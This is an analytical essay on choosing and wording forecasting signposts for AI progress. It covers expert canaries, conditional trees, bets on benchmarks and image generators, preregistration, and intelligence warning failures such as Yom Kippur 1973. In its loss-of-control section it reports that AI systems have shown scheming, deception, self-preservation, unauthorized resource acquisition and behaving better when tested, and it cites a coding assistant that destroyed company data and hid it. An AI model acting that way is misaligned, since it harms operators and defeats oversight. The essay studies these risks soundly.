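Their best example of a successful signpost comes from the oil company Shell, which was considering a very expensive platform in the Troll gas field in the North Atlantic, on the assumption that gas prices would hold. European countries had informally agreed to leave no more than 35% of their oil and gas markets to the Soviet Union, and a political thaw could end that agreement. Shell's planners reasoned that a thaw would need leaders, and they identified several possible ones, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev made Aganbegyan his chief economic adviser. The story is impressive, but the strategist Peter Schwartz told it in a book after the Soviet Union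 had begun to change, and a success recounted afterwards doesn't show how many of Shell's other signposts failed.

Planners are also likely to drop the wrong items when a list gets too long. The US Army had assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe. Dewar and colleagues list five ways that assumption could have failed: the threat could disappear, an enemy could overrun Europe, the Europeans could ask the Army to leave, American voters could force a withdrawal, or the United States could disband its army. The threat did disappear, though few planners would have picked that as the most plausible of the five.

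### Where to find candidates

To find out what might change in the next 30 years, the RAND team asked a group of analysts and Army officers to imagine waking from a 30-year sleep, knowing only that there had been no major nuclear war. They had to work out the Army's purpose in that world, but could first ask ten yes-or-no questions about it. Sixteen people began and fourteen finished all three rounds, in which they saw one another's questions and revised their own. The questions showed which changes mattered, such as whether the United Nations had enough military power to enforce its decisions. A forecaster can do the same with AI by imagining that she has slept until the end of 2028. She would choose the ten questions that would best show who had been right, and would leave out whether a new model had set a record.

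She can also ask specialists. Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone proposed a way to do this in 2020 because they thought existing work left a gap. Researchers had asked experts when advanced AI would arrive, but not why they disagreed or what would change their minds, and those measuring progress had no way to decide which measurements mattered most. Cremer and Whittlestone called the signs they sought canaries, after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air.

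In Cremer and Whittlestone's method, researchers first ask experts for the milestones on the way to some large change. The experts then draw a *causal map*, in which an arrow from one milestone to another means that progress on the first makes progress on the second more likely. The milestones with the most outgoing arrows are the canaries, since reaching one of them could open the way to many others. Cremer and Whittlestone tried out part of this method in *Canaries in Technology Mines*. They chose "high-level machine intelligence" as the large change, meaning AI that matches an average adult on the mental abilities needed for economically useful work. They interviewed 25 experts, mostly in machine learning and computer science but also in fields such as psychology, philosophy and animal cognition, about what the AI methods of the time couldn't do. The answers gave them 34 milestones, from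 grammar to common sense.

Two abilities stood out on the map. One was forming abstract, symbol-like representations, which Cremer and Whittlestone thought would support grammar, mathematical reasoning and concept formation. The other was flexible memory, the ability to store, retrieve and revise knowledge, which they thought would help systems keep learning and act where rewards come long after the actions that earned them. But they drew the map themselves, without the experts, and presented it as one of many possible maps.

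Six years later it is hard to say whether the map was right. AI systems write grammatical prose and prove difficult theorems, both of which the map placed after symbol-like representations, but nobody had written down a test for those representations, so nobody can say whether they came first. The canaries also serve a somewhat different purpose from the three-view table. A milestone that many others depend on may give early warning, but it can't distinguish the automation view from the institutions view if both predict it. In *Artificial Canaries*, a later version of the proposal, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) put more weight on early warning, hoping it would give the public time to debate an application before companies deployed it. They had already noted in the earlier paper that a good map of what AI still lacks could help researchers build it.

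*Conditional trees*, a method that the Forecasting Research Institute tested in 2024, are meant to find events that would change people's minds. An expert starts with a distant question and names nearer events that would alter her answer. She then estimates how likely each event is, and what her answer would be if it happened and if it didn't. The institute used the distant question of whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. It interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and obtained 75 questions.

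To compare the questions, the institute used a measure called *value of information*, which takes account of how far each answer would move a forecaster and how likely the forecaster thinks that answer is. One standard version measures uncertainty in bits:

uncertainty = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over the rival views and p is the probability of each. The value of a signpost is the uncertainty now minus the average uncertainty expected after the result. With three equally likely views, a forecaster starts with 1.58 bits. In the table above, the audit would remove 0.27 bits on average, the staff signpost 0.10, and the benchmark record none.

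This measure gives a low score to spectacular but unlikely events, which forecasters are often tempted to watch for. Suppose a forecaster considers whether, by the end of 2027, an AI system will design its own successor with no human help, and the successor will beat every other model. She gives this a 10% chance if the automation view is right, 1% if the institutions view is right and 0.1% if the stall view is right. If it happened, the probability of the automation view would rise from 33% to 90%. But the overall chance of its happening is under 4%, and the probabilities of the three views would barely change if it didn't happen. Its expected information is therefore only about 0.04 bits, less than a sixth of the audit's.

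In the institute's test, which used estimates from eight superforecasters, the average question from the conditional trees was about nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Eight people is a small sample, and the test measured only how much they expected to change their minds. For a question about 2100, nobody can check soon whether those changes would bring them closer to the truth.

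### Milestones from 25 interviews

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) give the largest recent collection of candidate signposts for the automation view in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. In August and September 2025 they interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere, out of 182 invited. They asked what milestones would show AI speeding up its own development, and often what evidence would change the interviewee's mind. Interviewees discussed such evidence in 22 of the interviews. Eight mentioned coding ability, and five mentioned *existence proofs*, meaning single demonstrations that a system can do something, even if not reliably.

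Some of these milestones had already been reached. One researcher at an AI company cited AI's performance in that summer's mathematics and programming contests. An event everyone already knows about can explain why someone holds a view, but it can't serve as a signpost for the future.

Other milestones have been reached since. Field and colleagues give the discovery of a new algorithm as an example of an existence proof, and this milestone has clearly been met. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), describes a new algorithm, in a form that researchers had sought for decades, for finding the cheapest way to connect a network. The three people who published it wrote that an AI model had generated the main ideas and that they had checked and simplified them.

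A researcher at a large technology company wanted to see models improve on benchmarks of judging research ideas, including ideas in areas they had not trained on. That has partly happened. Jaffe and Sherburn (October 2026), in *TasteVal*, found that Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments well enough on eight AI research tasks to be 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best of 24 human experts. But choosing experiments on set tasks is only part of judging ideas. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, tested recent models on the group's own work and found that they reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. Someone on the automation side could therefore mark the milestone as met while someone on the institutions side marked it as missed.

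A forecasting researcher said that heavy internal-only use of very advanced systems would point to a fast takeoff. In October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on a model performance index kept by the firm Artificial Analysis while only selected users had access to the model. Those users included outside customers, so this is at most a partial example. A company may also restrict a model because it is dangerous or expensive to run, and either could be true under the institutions view too.

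Two milestones have approximate dates. A PhD student expected AI to find significantly more efficient ways of training models within one or two years, or by about September 2027. The researcher who cited the contests wanted to see systems complete software tasks that take a person 40 hours, which he thought might need five more doublings in task length. He assumed one doubling every four months, following measurements by the research organisation METR, which puts the milestone at around April or May 2027. His milestone is almost a finished signpost, and a slower doubling would count against his forecast.

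Most of the other milestones have no date, so missing them can never count against the view behind them. Several are also hard to judge. A professor proposed that a model should write 10,000 lines of code "and they are all correct", but it is unclear who would check them, or against what. Interviewers met the same difficulty when they asked about red lines, limits that should set off a strong response from developers or governments. The forecasting researcher observed that the more concrete a line is, the less it has to do with the abstract danger behind it. A forecaster has to give up some concreteness or some relevance, but she can at least use two or three concrete signposts that miss the underlying idea in different ways.

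The 25 interviewees were not a random sample, and their opinions varied with where they worked. Most of those at leading AI companies saw a fairly clear path to automated research, while academics were more likely to expect major obstacles. Fifteen of the 25 distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and often treated the ideas as the harder part. Since both optimists and sceptics made this distinction, it is a good place to look for a signpost to which they would assign different odds.

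### A list whose items had all happened

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (February 2026) apply the intelligence services' method to AI safety in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. They propose a warning framework for cases where an AI system departs from its limits and its operators can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the results. The framework has seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without permission, pursuing a goal that training instilled by mistake, and gradual drift away from intended behaviour. It distinguishes an *indicator*, a behaviour to watch for, from an *indication*, a documented case of that behaviour.

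By the time of publication there were indications of all seven, some from controlled experiments and others from products in use. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge these indications and present the cases as evidence that the risk is real.

Suppose one person believes these behaviours will get worse as systems become more capable, until nobody can correct them, and another believes they are faults of current training that developers will learn to fix. In February 2026 both knew that all seven behaviours had occurred, so each would have given the list a probability of one. The likelihood ratio between their views is therefore also one, which means the list isn't evidence for either view over the other. It would have been more useful years earlier, for testing a third person's claim that no AI system would ever deceive its users.

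The origin of the list explains much of this. Its compilers drew the indicators partly from trends at AI companies and from incidents that had already happened, so it is not surprising that some have been observed. They also acknowledge that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control does not yet exist. They argue for acting largely because of the stakes, saying that even a 5% chance of the worst outcome should make governments treat it as a priority. A reader can accept that argument without treating the seven indicators as a test of anything.

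The framework can grade severity on a scale from 0 to 5. At level 0 nobody has observed any of the indicators, and at level 1 they appear only in research. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator, and level 3 covers consistent patterns across different uses. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, control has broken down, corrective measures no longer work, and the harm is large. A government or company could use such a scale, as Tkeshelashvili and colleagues intended, to agree in advance on how to respond as matters get worse.

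Levels 0 and 1 were already out of date when the framework was published, because real products had shown some of the behaviours. The boundaries higher up also need work. The framework's summary lists four signs of level 4 but doesn't make clear whether one is enough or all four are required. In one of its own cases, a coding assistant destroyed a company's data in 2025 and then hid what it had done. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues see deception, self-preservation and scheming in this behaviour, and the harm was measurable. If one sign is enough, the world had reached level 4 before the scale existed, but if all four are required, no single incident can reach that level, however bad it is.

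Incident counts, like those in the AI Incident Database, mean little without a measure of how much people use AI. A scale based on "isolated" and "widespread" incidents could rise a level simply because more people were using AI.

To test the concern itself, the two people would have to find a future observation on which their predictions differ. They might choose the signpost that the rate of deceptive behaviour on a fixed set of tests will fall by at least half over the next two generations of a company's models. If the optimist, who expects developers to fix the problem, gives this a 60% chance, and the pessimist, who expects it to get worse, gives it 20%, such a fall would favour the optimist's view by three to one. But the framework also cites evidence that systems can change their behaviour when they detect a test. The pessimist could reasonably argue that models will learn to behave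 well whenever there are signs that someone is watching, and raise her figure to 50%. The ratio would then be only 1.2, and they would do better to look for a measurement from ordinary use, where there are fewer signs of a test.

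## Wording, registering and judging a signpost

Once two people have found an event they disagree about, they have to describe it precisely enough that a stranger could tell whether it happened. A typical first attempt is "AI can do a software engineer's job." An enthusiast could call that true the first time an agent builds an app from a paragraph of instructions, while a sceptic could call it false as long as any company employs an engineer.

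### Rewording a vague claim

A usable version has to settle at least nine things. Here is one, with invented figures:

- *Tasks*: 50, drawn at random from the repairs and new features that engineers at three named companies finished in December 2027, each of which took one engineer one or two working days.
- *Threshold*: the judges accept at least 40 of the 50.
- *Help*: the system gets the request, the code and the documents that the engineer had. It may ask two questions per task, and nobody edits its work.
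- *Attempts*: one per task.
- *Cost*: at most $500 of computing per task.
- *Date*: the system was on sale to the public by 31 December 2027.
- *Data source*: a public file with the result and cost of all 50 tasks.
- *Judges*: two outside engineers, who see the AI's work mixed with the original engineers' work and don't know which is which. A third breaks ties.
- *Unclear cases*: if a task proves impossible to run, the next one in the random order replaces it. If the judges have not finished by 31 March 2028, the signpost is void and counts for neither side.

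The random draw stops either side from picking convenient tasks. Because the tasks are recent, the system is unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Suppose it passes 41 of them. The table gives results the same system might have had if the forecaster had changed one rule.

| Rule changed | Tasks passed, of 50 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | Met |
| Threshold of 45 instead of 40 | 41 | Missed |
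| No questions allowed | 36 | Missed |
| $100 per task instead of $500 | 31 | Missed |
| Tasks that took an engineer two weeks | 22 | Missed |

All five versions are reasonable readings of the original claim, so the forecaster has to choose one before she sees any results.

A looser rule can also let a weaker system pass. A system that completes 60% of tasks on a single try would pass about 30, well short of the threshold of 40. If it could try each task three times and submit the best result, it would complete as many as 93.6% of them (1 − 0.4³), and it could reach 40 even if its tries tended to fail on the same tasks. Someone would also have to pick the best of the three results, which is a form of human help.

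With 50 tasks, a system can reach the threshold partly by luck. One with a true success rate of 75% has about a 26% chance of passing at least 40. With 200 tasks and a threshold of 160, that chance falls to about 6%, but the judges have four times as much to read.

Published forecasts have handled some of these choices well. *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* defines "comparable speed" for a robot unloading a dishwasher as less than 120% of the average human time. In *AI and Its Consequences*, Khoja gives a 40% probability to a forecast about a system that spots violations of the touch-move rule in chess. The system should miss fewer than 1% of blatant violations and, in cases people find ambiguous, give a reasonable justification more than 90% of the time. Another forecast, on software tasks, relies on measurements by METR "and/or other publicly available evaluations".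 That wording also needs a rule for when two evaluations disagree.

### The same model at 100% and 70.3%

Forecasters often forget to specify the software used around the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based games without instructions, and its score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with human players. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, in November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the same model a score of 70.3%.

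The two scores come from different *harnesses*, meaning the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. In the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, called a provider adapter, uses the memory features the model's developer designed for it. For OpenAI's models, the adapter keeps the private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it gets long.

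OpenAI had complained about the standard arrangement in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves from its context. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games under this setup, and 38.3% with the two memory settings OpenAI uses in its own products.

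Suppose a forecaster had predicted in the spring that a model would score at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026. The prediction is correct if results with the adapter count, but not if only the standard harness counts, because the leading model there, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, has 81.2% according to Faisal. With a threshold of 60%, the prediction would have been correct either way.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, explains that the standard harness compares models on equal terms, while the adapter measures what a model can do with its developer's own tools. For a signpost about replacing engineers, the adapter is closer to what an employer would buy. For following a trend, either works if the forecaster uses the same one throughout. GPT-5.6 Sol's official score was 7.8%, and its successor GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the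 standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter, so a quoted jump from 7.8% to 99.9% compares results from two different tests.

The headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* errs the other way by overstating the harness's role. GPT-5.6 Sol had similar memory features in OpenAI's July test but scored only 38.3%, so most of the later gain probably came from the model. However, the July test used a different set of games.

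A cost limit could also have decided the outcome. A forecaster might sensibly have copied the $10,000 limit in the notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. None of the twelve GPT-6 Astra runs that ARC Prize published in September, six on each harness, would have qualified, because the cheapest cost $17,332. "Human level" is also an unclear threshold. People can solve all of the games, but OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public ones.

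### Scott Alexander's bet on image generators

Even a carefully worded signpost leaves something to judge. In June 2022 the image generator DALL-E 2 could usually draw every object in a request but often combined them wrongly, for example by putting the lipstick meant for a fox on an astronaut. The blogger Scott Alexander expected slightly better models to fix this within months. A reader called Vitor thought DALL-E 2 failed because it lacked any real model of the world, and that fixing this might be as hard as building human-level AI.

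Alexander reprints the terms of the test they agreed on in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. On 1 June 2025, they would generate ten images for each of five prompts, using the best image generator available, which Alexander would choose. The prompts were a stained-glass woman whose raven had a key in its mouth, a man looking at a cat in a top hat, a child on a llama with a bell on its tail, an astronaut holding a fox in lipstick, and a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball. Alexander would win $100 if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten images was correct in every detail. If they disagreed, the writer Gwern would judge.

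Three months later, in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander announced that he had won, crediting Google's Imagen with the cat, the llama and the basketball. Imagen refused to draw people, so he had replaced them with robots, and he accepted one as a farmer partly because it wore a little hat. In the same post he refused to credit DALL-E 2 with a farmer who stood in front of the cathedral instead of inside it, saying that he was "being unkind". Apparently without noticing, he was stricter with the model that had failed than with the one that would win him the bet. The limit of ten images also mattered, because by his count another Google model, PARTI, got two prompts right and drew a third correctly in its eleventh image.

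Readers objected, and the data-labelling company Surge AI asked ten of its workers to judge Imagen's pictures. Nine accepted the best cat. They split five to five on the best llama because some mistook the bell for a globe. None saw a farmer in the pictures meant to show one. Surge's staff called themselves AI optimists and expected models to pass soon, but they ruled that only the cat clearly met the terms. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait. In any case, the terms provided only for one test in 2025, not for an early win.

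Surge's founder, Edwin Chen, repeated the exercise with newer models and five raters. In *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, Chen (2024) reports that DALL-E 3 passed two of the five prompts. Nine of its ten cat images were good, but only two of its ten farmer images were. Midjourney failed on all 50 images. Chen's verdict also settled a Metaculus question, *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022), on which the community forecast had stood at 90% for yes. The question's criterion was "to Edwin Chen's satisfaction", so forecasters had to predict how strict Chen would be as well as how good the models would get.

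By late 2024, the result depended on who judged the images. In *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, a LessWrong user gave Google's Imagen 3 four out of five, based on only four images per prompt. Alexander, who had more reason to be generous, later gave the same model three. On 1 June 2025, a reader ran the prompts through ChatGPT 4o, which got all five right, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won. Gwern still had to make a judgment call, counting the basketball as red after allowing for the picture's yellow tint.

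The result clearly favours Alexander's view over Vitor's, since Vitor had expected the problem to need something much closer to human intelligence. It is weaker evidence that AI had mastered composition in general. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of current AI, accepts in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* that Alexander won on the specifics but disputes the larger conclusion. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten argued that public examples, which developers can train on, are a poor test of broad ability. The five prompts had been public for three years. Alexander himself tried a harder prompt, with a fox, lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper, a raven and a key, and 4o got it wrong.

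### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Marcus made a larger bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published on 30 December 2024, sets out the terms. If AI systems can perform at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. The terms rule out using ten entirely separate systems but allow some tailoring to each task.

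A panel of judges, whom both men must accept, has broad discretion and may take months to rule. The judges must decide whether a task was feasible at modest cost, for example $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody tried it. This prevents a miss due only to a task's lack of commercial value, but the judges may have to rule on experiments that never took place.

They have not ruled on anything yet. The right-hand column below is a rough reading of where matters stand in late 2026.

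| Task | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new film, including its twists and jokes, and summarise it without inventing anything | Plausible, but needs a trial on unseen films |
| 2. Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Probably close |
| 3. Write biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* length and quality without obvious inventions | Depends on how many errors the judges tolerate |
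| 4. Learn almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Strong evidence on some games, not on "almost any" |
| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Probably close, but the terms set no number of briefs |
| 6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Open, because "bug-free" is very hard to establish |
| 7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human help | No clear case |
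| 8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human help | No clear case |
| 9. Make Nobel-calibre, paradigm-shifting discoveries with little or no human help | Serious candidates in mathematics, but disputable |
| 10. Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check | Probably close, but needs 20 successes out of 20 |

The fourth task has the best public evidence. OpenAI's July article cites a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol completed a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training data ended. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels. But these are small games with fixed rules, and the July article reports only that GPT-5.6 Sol completed the first stages of the puzzle game Baba Is You. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus calls the ARC result impressive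 and predicts plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world.

Brundage loses if AI fails more than two tasks, so he needs it to manage at least one of tasks 7, 8 and 9, even if it manages the other seven. The ninth may be his best chance. Faisal mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, which Levent Alpöge produced working with Claude. The judges would have to decide whether a proof is a scientific discovery, whether this one shifted a paradigm, and how much of it was Alpöge's. For a book or a screenplay, the word "calibre" lets them decide without waiting for a prize committee, but they have to guess what one would think. The result of the whole bet could depend on one adjective that neither man defined.

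The two have since amended the terms. They added the comparison with *New York Times* obituaries to the third task. The tenth task originally covered "arbitrary" proofs. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, they limited it to proofs that rest on results already in libraries of formal mathematics, or within a set number of further pages, though they have left the number blank.

### Time stamps, hashes and version history

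A signpost is preregistered only if the forecaster can't quietly edit it later. The simplest protection is to publish it where someone else controls the posting date, such as a research registry or a forecasting site. A blog post is enough if an independent web archive holds a copy.

Some predictions have to stay private for a while, because they might influence the outcome or because developers could train on the test. A *cryptographic hash*, a fixed-length code that a computer calculates from a text, lets a forecaster prove later what she wrote. With the common SHA-256 method, the code has 64 characters. Changing one comma in the text gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same code. The forecaster publishes the code now and the text after the deadline, and anyone can recalculate the code and compare.

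She should add a long random string to the text before hashing it. Otherwise an opponent who suspects that it reads "yes, 70%" could hash that phrase with every percentage from 0 to 100 and see which one matches. She should also announce how many predictions she has hashed and promise to reveal them all, because someone who posts ten contradictory predictions can reveal only the one that came true. Alexander and Vitor could have used a hash to hide a second set of prompts until June 2025, which would have answered the complaint about public examples. The mathematicians behind First Proof, a test made of research questions, published their answers in encrypted form for a similar reason.

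Terms will sometimes need to change, as Marcus and Brundage's did. A version history should keep the old wording and give the date and reason for each change. If a change comes after relevant news, reporting the verdict under both versions is fairest.

Both sides should also register a probability, as Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky did for AI at the mathematical olympiad. Without one, nobody can work out how much the result should change anyone's mind. Betting odds are only a partial substitute. Brundage risks $20,000 to win $2,000, so he can expect to make money only if his chance of winning is above 20/22, or about 91%. The odds are little guide to what Marcus believes, and he and Brundage warn readers not to infer his beliefs from them. An early forecast by 54 people on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning.

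### When people depart from the plan

Registration works only if somebody compares the result with the plan. Claesen and colleagues (2021) made this comparison in *Comparing dream to reality* for 27 preregistered studies from the journal *Psychological Science*. Only two followed their plans completely. Of the other 25, one disclosed every departure and nine disclosed none. Most departures concerned sample size, the rules for excluding data, and the statistical analysis.

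Medical trials have stricter rules and did little better. Goldacre and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against the outcomes the researchers had said they would measure. They found discrepancies that called for a correction in 58 trials (87%). On average, a trial added more than five outcomes without declaring them. The team wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

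A departure can be sensible, for example when a company withdraws the model that a signpost names and the forecaster has to substitute another or give up. But these researchers had registries, reviewers and editors checking their work, and an individual who follows AI in her spare time usually has none of those. She could ask someone who disagrees with her to compare the final verdict with the original wording, since that person has the best reason to look closely.

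*Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (Szollosi et al., 2020) raises a more basic objection. If a theory is too weak to predict what the data should look like, registering a test of it in advance doesn't make the test more informative. Nor does registration fix a bad measure, such as the five odd pictures, which covered little of what people mean by composition.

The objection is right about the limits of registration. *The Value of Preregistration for Psychological Science* (Lakens, 2019) defends it on the narrower grounds that it lets other people judge how capable a test was of proving a claim wrong. Alexander's bet supports this argument. Because the terms were public, Surge could overrule the early claim, and Marcus could accept the result while saying exactly what he thought it failed to establish. Alexander ended his post by inviting people who still disagreed to bet again. A few dozen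 new prompts, with only their hashes published before the day of the test, would be a much better measure than the original five.

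## How warning lists have worked and failed in intelligence services

Intelligence services have used preset lists of signs to watch for war since the late 1940s, and their mistakes have done far more harm than a lost bet. They have kept good records of some failures, but until recently they rarely measured how well the lists worked.

### Cynthia Grabo on indicator lists

Cynthia Grabo's *Warning Intelligence* traces the American lists to the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948 and 1949. Grabo was a warning analyst at the US Department of Defense for 30 years, mostly for the Watch Committee, where the intelligence agencies met at least once a week from 1950 to 1975 to look for signs of attack.

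A country that intends to attack has to supply its troops, move them or put them on alert, and give an order. It will probably do many other things, such as preparing its public. Analysts listed these steps as specifically as they could, so "mobilization" might become a dozen separate items. But even a major crisis involved only a small share of the items on a full list, and spies and sensors detected only a small share of those, so a mostly empty list did not mean an attack was unlikely.

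The services also tried sorting the items into early, middle and late signs, but largely gave this up because the order was unreliable. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had moved to the border in early May, whereas all the preparations for the Soviet intervention in Hungary in 1956 took a few days.

Grabo trusted military signs more than political ones. A country must take few political steps before attacking, and it can easily fake them. Germany signed its pact with the Soviet Union about a week before the Second World War, and almost everyone understood that it meant war, but Japan avoided giving any such hint before Pearl Harbor. A sudden, massive build-up of troops is harder to hide and too expensive to stage for no reason. She also thought most failures came from misreading information the services already had, and that a warning was useless unless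 the person who had to act on it believed it.

Ticking off items on a list did not by itself produce warnings. Analysts got more from a chronology of everything unusual, including events nobody could explain, ordered by when each event happened rather than when they heard of it. Few analysts kept such a chronology, which is close to a news diary, because it took so much time.

By the early 1960s the main American warning list had 123 items. In *A Study in Indications Methodology*, Ramsey and Boerner tried to find out which items would help an analyst tell one kind of hostile action from another. They tested 28 items against seven hypotheses, including a surprise attack, a limited war, and a diplomatic crisis with no military intent. Five experienced people rated how strongly each item counted for or against each hypothesis, from +2 to −2, making 196 judgements each. The raters agreed closely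 on many items but barely at all on others, and some of the disagreement disappeared once they had settled what the hypotheses meant. When Ramsey and Boerner averaged the ratings for eight of the items, the results for limited war and guerrilla war were very similar, so those items would have done little to help an analyst tell which was coming.

The 28 items included both more belligerent Soviet propaganda and a sudden shift to softer propaganda. Either can be a reasonable sign, since soft words might lull a victim before a surprise attack. But if analysts merely counted the items they had observed, almost any change in Soviet tone would raise the count. Ramsey and Boerner considered their method sound because the results agreed with intuition, but they did not compare the ratings with the signs that had come before real wars.

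### Israel in 1973

On 6 October 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. About 80% of the Israeli army were reservists. Israel's plans for mobilising them assumed that military intelligence would give at least two days' warning, but it gave less than ten hours.

The Agranat Commission (1974), which investigated the failure for the Israeli government, blamed much of it on a belief it called "the conception". Military intelligence held that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel and paralyse the Israeli air force, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. According to the Wilson Quarterly (2014), military intelligence also believed Egypt would wait until it had Scud missiles to deter Israeli raids on its territory.

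The belief came from good intelligence. Brookings' *Enigma*, a history of the failure, traces it to Ashraf Marwan, the son-in-law of Egypt's former president Nasser and a confidant of his successor, Anwar Sadat. Marwan had volunteered to spy for Israel and handed over Egypt's actual plan of attack. Sadat did at first think he needed the bombers and missiles. Israeli analysts therefore watched for them, and at the end of 1972 they put the probability that Egypt would try to cross the Suez Canal in 1973 at "close to zero".

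But Sadat had changed his mind during 1972. He now planned to take a narrow strip of land across the canal, protect it with anti-aircraft missiles he already had, and force negotiations. He didn't need long-range bombers for that. According to Brookings, Marwan told the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, about the new thinking in 1973. The heads of the Mossad and of military intelligence later disagreed about what the Mossad had passed on.

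It isn't clear that Egypt still lacked the weapons. Libyan Mirage and Iraqi Hunter aircraft reached Egypt in April 1973. *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013) argues from the minutes of Israeli meetings that these aircraft fulfilled the condition, and that the government reacted by ordering the army to prepare for war at the end of the summer. Scuds followed in August. But on the night before the attack, Marwan told the head of the Mossad that Egypt's new surface-to-surface missiles were not operational and that 12 of its pilots were still in the Soviet Union learning to fly the MiG-23, according to a telegram reproduced in Israel State Archives' *The fateful telegram to Yisrael Lior*. The commission's wording of the condition, "sufficient air power", doesn't specify a number of aircraft, a range or a standard of readiness. An analyst could therefore have judged it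 met in April or August by counting deliveries, or never met by requiring working missiles and the newest fighters.

Signs of war accumulated quickly that autumn. On 25 September King Hussein of Jordan flew secretly to Israel and told Prime Minister Golda Meir that the Syrian army was in position to attack and that he thought Egypt would join. On 1 October Egypt began what it called an exercise along the canal. By 3 October, aerial photographs showed 850 Syrian tanks near the front, up from 250 in the spring, and 31 anti-aircraft missile batteries, up from 2. Aryeh Shalev, the head of research in military intelligence, told ministers that the Egyptians were only exercising and that the Syrians were probably afraid of an Israeli attack after losing 13 aircraft in an air battle in September.

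On 5 October 1973, Soviet transport planes began taking the families of Soviet diplomats and advisers out of Egypt and Syria, which made little sense if only an exercise was coming. Israeli military intelligence responded with a 43-paragraph appraisal in which it again rated the probability of war as low.

To use invented numbers, suppose an analyst had given war a 5% chance before the evacuation, and thought such an evacuation would happen before half of all wars but only 1% of exercises. The likelihood ratio is 50, so the evacuation raises the probability of war from 5% to 72%. But if the analyst thinks war is impossible until certain weapons arrive, the probability starts at zero and stays there, because fifty times zero is zero. The analyst then only has to find a harmless explanation for each new fact, and Shalev's explanations were not stupid.

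Past success made the conception harder to question. In April Marwan had warned that war would begin in mid-May, military intelligence had disagreed, and no war came. Shalev reminded the ministers of this on 3 October. But most months pass without a war whether or not the conception is right, so a quiet May was weak evidence for it. Many Israelis have since believed that Egypt was about to attack in May and that a partial mobilisation put it off. If so, the analysts were wrong. *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* rejects that story and links the call-up of reservists to an Independence Day parade. But warnings are often hard to score, because people who believe a warning may prevent the event.

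The conception also reduced the evidence that came in. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, chose not to switch on some special listening equipment and refused to call up more analysts. Egypt made the problem worse by hiding its plan from most of its own soldiers. Of the 4,000 captured soldiers Israel later questioned, one had known on 3 October that war would start on the 6th, and 95% had learned of it only on the morning it began. Until then, they had thought they were on an exercise and behaved accordingly.

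Marwan told the head of the Mossad that the chance of an attack the next day was 99%. He also confirmed an earlier report, which had correctly warned that a large Egyptian exercise might turn into a war. He expected the attack towards evening, but it came at two in the afternoon and began a war that killed 2,656 Israelis.

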